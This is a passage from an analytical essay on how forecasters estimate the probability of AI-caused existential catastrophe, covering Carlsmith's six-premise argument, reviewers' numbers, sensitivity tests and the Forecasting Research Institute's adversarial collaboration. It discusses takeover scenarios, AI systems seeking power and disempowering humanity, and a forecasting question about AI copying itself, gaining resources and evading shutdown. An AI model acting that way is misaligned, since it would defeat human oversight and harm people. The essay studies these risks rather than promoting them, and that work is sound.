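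The individual answers from 2022 are more informative. Eighteen of the 21 forecasters gave a single number as their total, and thirteen of those totals match the product of the forecaster's own premises, apart from rounding. These forecasters had probably just multiplied, so their totals can't serve as a check on their products. One more entry is an average of two sets of answers and can't be checked. That leaves four forecasters who departed from their products:

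- Two went up a great deal, one from 0.4% to 15% and the other from 0.007% to 5%.
- One went up from 2.8% to 5%.
- One came down, from 16% to 12%.

The forecaster whose premises multiply to 0.007% gave the last three premises probabilities of 7%, 5% and 6%. Numbers so close to the 5% total suggest that the forecaster was estimating the overall chance of each event, without assuming that the earlier premises were true. If so, the forecaster believed the 5% figure, and the product is meaningless.

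Good Judgment added a question about the multiple-stage fallacy to the final section of the survey. After describing the fallacy, it asked forecasters whether the product of their probabilities for the premises differed significantly from a direct estimate, and in which direction. By then, most forecasters would already have had a product in mind, and they had just read which bias to look for. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign half the forecasters to estimate the overall probability without seeing the premises, and compare their answers with the other half's products.

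### Merge, split or negate the premises

An estimator can also describe the same argument with a different number of premises. Carlsmith did this in the appendix to his report, hoping to counter the effect of having many stages. His shorter version has three premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build the systems (65%).
2. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%).
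3. Deployed systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the original six. He lowered the second from 40% to 35% because the shorter list no longer assumes strong incentives, and he expected that without such incentives fewer dangerous systems would look attractive enough to deploy.

These numbers are slightly inconsistent. If all six original premises hold, the three merged premises also hold, so the three can't be less likely to hold together than the six. The 20% would have to be at least 22.6% to be consistent with the original estimate. The discrepancy hardly matters here, since both totals round to 5% and Carlsmith regarded small differences as noise. But if someone's merged total were a fifth of their original one, the same comparison would reveal a serious error.

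Carlsmith then restated the argument in positive terms. He gave a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the systems by 2070. If somebody can, he gave a 65% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build, and if they are, an 80% chance that no catastrophe follows. The chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe is then 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80, or about 95%. But each of these three percentages is 100% minus one of his earlier figures, so the two versions had to agree. Carlsmith doubted that the exercise did much to reduce bias, especially since he had got used to thinking in six premises, though he found it somewhat helpful. It would be a stronger test if people who had never seen the original list estimated the probabilities in each version from scratch.

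The amount of detail in a description can change the probability people give it. In support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, *s*, and the probability people give to A rather than B is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Splitting a description into particular possibilities, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to increase its support. In one of their experiments, people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Others gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%.

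Suppose somebody gives "catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 4, so their estimate of catastrophe is 20%. A list of premises draws attention to the many ways a catastrophe could fail to happen, such as nobody being able to build the systems, nobody wanting to, or safe ones turning out to be easy to build. If this raises the support for "no catastrophe" to 9, the estimate falls to 10%. If they instead read a list of ways AI could destroy humanity, and the support for "catastrophe" doubles to 2, the estimate rises to 33%. Both changes can happen without them learning anything new.

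Such changes aren't always mistakes, because a list may remind people of something they had overlooked. According to the theory, people's probabilities for two plain, opposite descriptions should add up to about 100%, so asking about "no catastrophe" instead of "catastrophe" shouldn't make much difference. Unpacking only one of them could make a large difference, so it's better to describe both in equal detail.

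Splitting a premise can reveal a condition that nobody had noticed. Carlsmith thought a much longer version of his argument might be valuable for that reason, though he didn't attempt one. But splitting also gives the author more chances to set a probability too low. A commenter on the reviews of his report pointed out that leaving a factor out has the same effect as giving it 100%. If an author added ten practically certain conditions, such as that vacuum decay hasn't destroyed the universe first, and gave each 99%, the total would fall by almost a tenth.

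Experiments on whether splitting a problem into parts makes people more accurate have given mixed results. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported in 1994 that it helped people estimate extremely large quantities they were very unsure about, but often made their estimates of more ordinary quantities worse. The experimenters could look up the right answers, which nobody can do for the probability of a single catastrophe, so we can't use these results to judge whether six premises are better than three or one.

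### Vary the inputs

A sensitivity test shows how much the total depends on uncertain numbers. The author gives each premise the lowest and highest values that seem reasonable, then multiplies the low values together and the high values together. Carlsmith's high values gave about 40%, compared with his central estimate of 5%. If all six premises were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 61% to produce 5% and about 86% to produce 40%. Either probability could be reasonable for a claim about the next half-century, yet the totals differ by a factor of eight.

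The total reaches either extreme only if all six premises are wrong in the same direction. This would be very unlikely if the premises were unrelated, and Carlsmith got a somewhat narrower spread of totals when he drew a value for each one at random from a range. He noted that the random draws missed some of the correlations between premises. For instance, someone who is too optimistic about how hard it is to make AI safe is probably also too optimistic about how much damage it will do.

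Changing one premise at a time shows where a large disagreement could come from. If Carlsmith became certain of either of his 40% premises, his total would rise from 5% to 12.8%. Certainty about either of his 65% premises would raise it to 7.9%, and certainty about both 40% premises would raise it to 32%. So correcting one or two of his premises can't raise the total above 50%, unless someone also adds routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

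A wide range doesn't make every number in it equally good or justify quoting the low end. If someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 40%, their overall probability of catastrophe is a little over 20%, almost all of it from the 40% possibility. Carlsmith remarked that the variation towards higher risk might be especially worrying.

### Draw the inputs from a survey

Bates used the spread in people's answers and reached a very different conclusion. Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations even though the average number expected may be large. If there is a 50% chance of billions of civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the average is enormous, but seeing none isn't surprising. Bates suspected that averages could be just as misleading about AI.

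For each simulated forecast, Bates picked one survey respondent's answer to the first premise at random, another respondent's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplied the answers. Of the 5,000 forecasts, about half were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Low answers have so much influence because a later high answer can't offset them. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged. When the answers vary widely, most sets of six include at least one low enough to make the product small.

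The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated forecasts. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product, and very small numbers pull it down much further than they pull down the ordinary average. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% in one possible world and 0.5% in another, the ordinary average is about 25% and the geometric mean is 5%. Somebody who thinks the two worlds equally likely should give catastrophe a probability of about 25%, because there is a 50% chance of being in the world where the risk is 50%. An insurer that based its prices on the geometric mean would pay out about five times what it took in over many such cases.

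Randomly mixing the answers doesn't reduce the ordinary average. If the answers to different premises are drawn independently, the expected product equals the product of the averages, which in this survey was about 18.7%. The drop to 1.6% therefore comes from using the geometric mean. Bates acknowledged that readers could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and wanted them to pay more attention to the whole distribution. There are respectable arguments for using a geometric mean of odds to pool the opinions of equally competent forecasters, but the simulated forecasts aren't opinions that anyone held, because each one combines answers from different people. A respondent's 10% also expresses one person's uncertainty about the actual world, and isn't evidence of a separate world with a 10% risk.

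Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model's structure, a list of necessary conditions, already tends to produce low totals, and that the sampling makes this worse. Among many respondents, some will stay too close to 50% or fail to condition on the earlier steps, even if the question tells them to. A single careful person might avoid these errors, but when answers are mixed at random, one bad answer can ruin a forecast even if the other five are good.

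Jenner expected that the same survey and analysis would give a far higher risk if the model listed conditions for survival, as Soares's does, because a few low answers about those conditions would make most of the simulated worlds look doomed. He thought this result would be just as bad. He suggested that people who want to use the method should build several models with different structures and take a weighted average of their results, though he wasn't very fond of that approach either. For example, if a model that gives 3% has a weight of 80% and one that gives 70% has a weight of 20%, the average is 16.4%. Most of that comes from the less trusted model, so the choice of weights matters more than any refinement of the 3%.

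Bates agreed that uncertainty about a model's structure matters, but had held the structure fixed to study the inputs. A companion essay changed one structural assumption by allowing alignment to be solved either before or after dangerous AI arrives. This reduced the estimated risk by about a third, so changing the structure doesn't always raise the estimate.

### Allow for the argument being wrong

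None of these variations covers the possibility that the whole argument is mistaken. When a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, according to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, it gives the chance on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

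Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and even if the argument is unsound, the disaster has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is unsound and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one in a billion accident.

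Ord and colleagues give reasons to think that one in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. One study of medical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives may depend on them. Errors in the underlying model can be much larger than errors in arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose fallout killed a Japanese fisherman, predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium.

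Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. They used an argument of around 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

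Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case five years after the collider started running. The case relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year. A flawed safety argument can still reach the right conclusion, so the risk if the argument fails needs its own estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that this is usually the hardest number to find.

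The correction matters most for extreme estimates. Someone who estimates a 5% risk, but would estimate 20% if their argument were unsound, should move only to 5.15% if they see a 1% chance that it is. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom, but would estimate 50% if their argument were unsound, should fall to about 99.5% given the same 1% chance. This reduces the odds of doom from 9,999 to 1 to about 195 to 1.

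### Thorstad's one in five million

Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% is an obvious candidate for the correction. In his review of Carlsmith's report, he gave the six steps probabilities of 75%, 20%, 0.1%, 30%, 0.5% and 98%. Some of these are high. He put the chance of the systems becoming possible by 2070 at 75%, above Carlsmith's 65%, and the chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 98%. His total is so low mainly because he gave only 0.1% to safe systems being much harder to build and 0.5% to the damage growing into the disempowerment of humanity, which multiply to one in 200,000.

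He had reasons for both. He wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, and thought Carlsmith hadn't made clear what kind of planning and awareness the argument required of them. In his view, if nobody has given a good reason to expect a behaviour, there is little reason to think that preventing it will be very hard. He also doubted that any loss of power would be permanent.

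The table shows what happens to his total, which is 0.000022% before rounding, if we allow for his reasoning being unsound.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Total risk | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.00012% | about 5 times |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | about 450 times |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | about 4,500 times |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | about 45,000 times |

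With 1% for each, almost the entire total comes from the possibility of error, and Thorstad's own six numbers hardly matter. This seems to show that his estimate was far too low, and some readers of the reviews needed no formula to think so. One said he had guffawed at the figure and recommended that the reviewers practise calibration. Another replied in the same discussion that extremely low credences are fine in principle, because anyone who divides 100% among millions of possibilities must give some of them almost nothing. (The second reader still found some of the reviewers' numbers ridiculous.)

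Lotteries show why the critic has to justify both of the 1% figures. Suppose a ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning the jackpot. If we allow a 1% chance that our reasoning about the lottery is unsound, and a 1% chance of winning if it is, the ticket's chance rises a thousandfold, to one in ten thousand. This is plainly wrong, because the second 1% is far too high. We might well have made a mistake, such as misreading the number of tickets, but after almost any mistake the chance of winning would still be tiny.

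For AI, a critic could defend the corresponding figure by arguing that if Thorstad's reasons don't hold, we have no particular ground for thinking that AI systems won't seek power, or that people could always recover. In that case, 1% might seem modest. But "unsound" covers smaller faults too. For example, Thorstad might be wrong about how hard it is to prevent power-seeking but right that people would regain control. Ord and colleagues point out that independent arguments for the same conclusion make an estimate much more robust, because the conclusion loses its support only if they all fail. If Thorstad's two main reasons each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be only 1%.

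Errors in the two estimates may not be independent. A person who greatly underestimates what future AI systems will be able to do could be wrong about both. Thorstad's fifth probability also applies only to a future in which a claim he gave a 0.1% chance has turned out to be true and AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who had thought that claim so unlikely should then ask what else they were wrong about. His critic can make this point without a general formula. Raising his 0.5% to 10% would multiply his total by 20, to about 0.0004%, which is still far below most other estimates.

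Thorstad could also answer that his numbers already allow for error. A report on a particle collider calculates a risk from a theory that may be false, whereas a credence of 0.1% is supposed to express everything a person believes, including doubts about their own reasoning. If Thorstad had included those doubts, adding 1% for unsoundness would count them twice. The critic can still ask whether he did include them, and how he became confident enough to settle on 0.1%.

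Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their own formula could be misapplied. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% raises the risk in their example from one in a billion to about one in ten million. Another objection is that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Thorstad's critics would say that AI differs from the pencil because Carlsmith has described a mechanism. They and Thorstad disagree about whether that mechanism is plausible enough to justify a probability of 1%.

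## Find the premises on which the estimators differ

Thorstad's total is so low mainly because of two premises. Whenever people have estimated the same premises, anyone can find the ones they disagree on and ask about those, which is more useful than arguing about the totals.

### Six reviewers and Carlsmith

The table shows the probabilities that Carlsmith and six of his reviewers assigned, with short names for the premises. "Timelines" is the premise that the systems become possible and affordable by 2070, and "alignment difficulty" is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones.

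| Estimator | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Serious damage | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | not given | 2% |
| An anonymous reviewer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
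| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Estimators can reach similar totals from very different premises. Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's totals differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. But Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power, while Aschenbrenner gave the same 40% probability as Carlsmith that alignment would be difficult. Aschenbrenner's total is low because he expected the systems to arrive later, thought people could correct misbehaving ones fairly easily, and suspected that any systems that escaped correction would have only subtly wrong values. A good argument that alignment is hard would raise Garfinkel's total a lot and Aschenbrenner's much less.

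Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave a lower total than Carlsmith because he thought there was only a 10% chance that the systems would become possible by 2070. But he was more worried about the systems themselves. If they do become possible by then, his other estimates imply a 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.75 = 17% chance that they disempower humanity, compared with about 8% for Carlsmith. With a later deadline, he might well have given the higher total.

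### Dividing the gap between the premises

Because both totals are products, the ratio between them is the product of the ratios for each premise. Carlsmith's total is about 12.7 times Garfinkel's. Taking logarithms turns the product of ratios into a sum, so each premise's share of the difference is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 12.7.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
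|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 30% | 2.2 | 30% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 15% | 2.7 | 39% |
| Serious damage | 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 11% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.3 | 9% |

Alignment difficulty and timelines together account for about 69% of the gap. If Garfinkel adopted Carlsmith's numbers for both, his total would rise from 0.4% to 2.3%, and Carlsmith's total would be only 2.2 times as high as his.

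The same calculation works for the highest and lowest estimates in the table. Kokotajlo's 65% is about 160 times Garfinkel's total. Alignment difficulty accounts for 32% of that gap, disempowerment for 23% and timelines for 19%. Another 8% doesn't come from any premise, because Kokotajlo's total is higher than the product of the probabilities he gave the premises.

This is arithmetic, not an established test, and it can mislead in several ways. A premise's share of the gap can exceed 100% when disagreements partly cancel. The anonymous reviewer's total is less than half of Carlsmith's, but the reviewer put the probability of serious damage at only 10%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%. With Carlsmith's figure, the reviewer's total would have been about 15%. On a log scale, that premise accounts for 229% of the gap, and the other premises together offset the extra 129%.

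The shares also depend on how the premises are worded. Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is only 1.3 times Garfinkel's 75%, but Garfinkel's 25% chance that it would not be one is five times Carlsmith's 5%. The shares also don't show where a disagreement began. Someone who expects the systems to arrive late may also expect researchers to have more time to make them safe, so a single belief about the pace of progress can lower the probabilities they give to both the timelines and alignment difficulty premises.

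### Concentrated gaps and even gaps

When most of a gap comes from one or two premises, critics can focus on those. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for 84% of the gap between Carlsmith's and Thorstad's estimates. Critics can first check whether both people read those premises in the same way. Another of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers gave the last premise far less than 0.1%, which may have been a misreading. If the readings match, critics can then compare reasons. Garfinkel doubted the claim of instrumental convergence as Carlsmith had stated it, and distrusted the comparison with human evolution. Both are doubts about AI rather than errors in procedure, so this part of the gap looks like a difference in judgement.

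A gap spread evenly across the premises is harder to interpret. If one person gives six premises 90% each and another gives them 60% each, their totals are 53% and 4.7%, and each premise accounts for a sixth of the gap. The lower estimator may have one belief that bears on all six, such as confidence that people usually notice and fix dangerous technology. Or they may be lowering every number out of caution, which is an error of method when the numbers will be multiplied. Asking them for a separate reason at each premise helps to tell these apart. Someone with such a belief should be able to explain how it applies to each premise, and should give a high probability, such as 95%, to a premise where it doesn't apply.

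It also helps to look at the person's estimates of unrelated risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that forecasters who worried most about AI also gave relatively high probabilities to a catastrophe with no obvious link to AI. The paper concludes that either experts on catastrophic risk are too pessimistic or superforecasters are too optimistic, with the first more likely. People who are pessimistic about catastrophes may be more likely to study them, and their work may never correct their pessimism, whereas superforecasters become less accurate if they are too optimistic about ordinary events. But the correlation could also come from a correct belief that bears on many risks, such as that governments handle emergencies badly.

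### Two months of organised disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out why estimates of AI risk differ so widely. In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration between eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all eleven had earlier given less than a 1% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The organisers looked for some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

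Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition, which was narrower than Carlsmith's, covered extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived permanently under the control of AI would not have counted.

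The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. In these calls they tried to summarise each other's views and think of evidence that would change their minds. Most of the sceptics also questioned specialists in AI risk from organisations including DeepMind.

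After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited the reaction of governments and the public to AI in the weeks after GPT-4's release, and a fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that the definition excluded. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's median odds were still about 210 times the sceptics', down from about 330 times. Much of this small change came from news rather than the discussion.

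The medians also don't show how much people disagreed within each group. The sceptics' final estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2%, a 20,000-fold range, and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%. The most worried sceptic was much closer to the least worried member of the concerned group than to some other sceptics.

A survey at the end gives moderate evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Each side's summary of its opponents' best arguments closely matched what the opponents themselves wrote. For example, one concerned participant, under the pseudonym Yael, wrote "extinction looks conjunctive" as an argument for the sceptics and "non-extinction looks conjunctive" as an argument for the concerned side. However, some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its force.

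It isn't unusual for adversarial collaborators to keep their opinions. Of the past participants questioned for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

### How much the cruxes explained

A *crux* is a question whose answer would noticeably change a person's estimate. The organisers and participants collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all about whether an event would happen by 2030. They turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

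For each event C, forecasters gave its probability and their estimate of existential catastrophe, U, if it happened. The two possible later estimates must average out to the present one, so the estimate if C doesn't happen is

P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) / (1 − P(C)).

Suppose someone puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 20%. If they think event C has a 35% chance of happening and would raise their estimate to 28% if it did, they must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. A good crux for an individual has a fair chance of happening and would change their estimate a lot. An event that would move someone from 20% to 90% is of little use if they think it has a one in a million chance of happening.

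The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. For comparison, the medians before anyone considered these events were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
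| Two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least 5% to extinction from AI by 2100 | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
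| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |

The question about independent testers did most to bring the two sides together. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find all three abilities by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair. Yael started at 22.9%, and would go to 30.5% if the testers found the abilities and 19.4% if they didn't. A sceptic with the pseudonym Blake started at 0.20% and would hardly move either way. If we combine their opinions and give the finding a 22% chance, their expected gap is

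0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 percentage points.

They started 22.7 points apart, so the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. If the testers found the abilities, this pair would disagree more. They would come closer mainly if the testers found nothing alarming and Yael became less worried.

No single question about the next few years could have closed much of the gap from the sceptics' side, because someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a one in ten chance that it will ever reach 1%. But the organisers didn't ask how people's estimates would change if several surprising things happened together, which might matter much more than any one of them. Some of the quick answers were also unstable. In a ten-minute version of the question about AI killing people, the concerned group's median estimate after such events was 37%, compared with 17% in the longer version.

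These results suggest that missing near-term evidence explains a small part of the disagreement. They also help to test the sceptics' method. An estimate is faulty if no evidence could raise it, but the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if testers found the dangerous abilities. A critic could still reasonably ask why the estimate would reach only 1.3% after AI systems had twice killed large numbers of people, with more deaths the second time.

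Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Concerned participants would become much less worried if well-known alignment researchers did, while the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their opinions might be no more convincing than their current views. Deferring to people whose reasoning you trust isn't an error in itself, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, they may all respond too slowly to outside evidence.

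Some popular topics turned out not to matter much. The median participant on each side wouldn't change their estimate at all on learning whether the American economy had grown by an average of 4% a year up to 2030, or whether the government had required testing of AI systems before deployment. A large difference in forecasts isn't always a crux either, because people can disagree about what the forecast outcome would imply for the risk. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But ten participants thought that such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

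### Longer deadlines and milder disasters

The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause any of several bad outcomes in the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10.

| When the first bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
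| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group gave about a 40% chance of a bad outcome by 3023, and the sceptics about 30%. (The medians in a column don't have to add up to 100%.) They disagreed much more about extinction. The median chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the sceptics. Even before 2100, the groups differed less than fivefold on the whole list, because it includes outcomes that the sceptics took more seriously. For example, the median sceptic gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI and cause a large fall in well-being this century, twice the concerned group's 2%.

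Some of the gap comes from different views about how many people would survive. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics gave a median of 1% and the concerned group gave 32%. That is still a 32-fold difference, but the groups' final estimates for existential catastrophe differed about 170-fold. Many sceptics thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places.

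Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains little of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays in putting new systems to use. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

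These are mostly differences in judgement about what happens after AI becomes very capable. Sharing information can't easily reduce them, since nobody has observed a world with such systems. But they are much more specific than a disagreement between 0.12% and 20%, and people can look for evidence on each, for example by measuring how quickly companies adopt new AI systems.

### Who has to prove what

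Many of these differences came from two starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought the rapid extinction of humanity would need a lot of explaining. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. They therefore thought that human survival alongside much more capable AI would need explaining.

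Each side could therefore accuse the other of failing to prove its case. One sceptic complained of a lack of convincing argument that a superintelligent AI would decide to eliminate nearly all humans. Another sceptic, asked for the concerned side's best points, wrote that sceptics had given no convincing argument against worrying about instrumental convergence. If each side waits for the other to prove its case, both can keep their original estimates indefinitely.

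The sceptics also generally distrusted arguments with many logical steps and wanted demonstrations, while the concerned group was more willing to follow such arguments. This is a difference in judgement as long as the sceptics are equally wary of theoretical arguments for safety. A concerned participant who relies on the fate of the mammoths should explain why that comparison is better than one with domesticated animals or earlier technologies.

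The collaboration didn't check whether each participant had reached their number by a sound method. Several sceptics argued that extinction requires many steps, some of them very unlikely. Any who multiplied the probabilities of those steps without conditioning them properly would have made the same error as Silver, however well they understood the opposing case. The study is good evidence against misunderstanding as the main cause of the disagreement, but much weaker evidence against errors of method.

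### Predicting other people's forecasts

The project followed a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did so most accurately tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe. This may be because careful people are better both at predicting others' forecasts and at estimating risks, in which case some of the high estimates would reflect poorer forecasting.

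But predicting other people's estimates well doesn't show that someone is right about AI. If participants assume, as people often do, that others think much as they do, those whose own estimates are near the middle of the group will predict the group best without knowing more about the risk. When most of the group gives low estimates, this alone would make people with high estimates look like worse predictors. Effort could matter too, since people who read many other forecasts will get better at guessing them and may also move their own estimates towards them. The finding is therefore weak evidence of error in some high estimates, and it can't show which ones.

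### Unfamiliar arguments

Missing evidence is more likely to explain disagreement among AI researchers in general, many of whom have never spent 80 hours on the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who worked in or studied machine learning or AI safety. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated.

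The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Familiarity also may not cause concern, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. AI safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship. They were much more familiar with the concepts and much more concerned, so this small group could have produced a good part of the correlation. Field's response rate was only about 10%.

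People may also have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field tested the effect of new information more directly by giving each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random. One, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was about the dangers of misaligned AI, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is no substitute for a proper introduction to the subject, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics would worry more if they knew more.

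People with high estimates may also lack relevant knowledge, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts. The survey gives some reason to ask whether a person with a low estimate has come across the main arguments, and whether a person with a high one knows how present systems work. It gives no reason to assume that either lacks this knowledge, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration still gave 0.12% after studying the arguments at length.

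### Facts, causes and values

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of disagreement in interviews rather than survey answers. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests are mostly scientists and technologists. They then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one and looked for incompatible premises.

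Many disagreements follow from others. If two people disagree about whether there will be time to test AI systems because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, only the disagreement about speed is a root. Koçak and colleagues sorted the root disagreements by type and compared these with the types of premise the speakers used.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
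|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Many well-behaved AI systems would contain one that misbehaves | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 25.7% | 10.7% |
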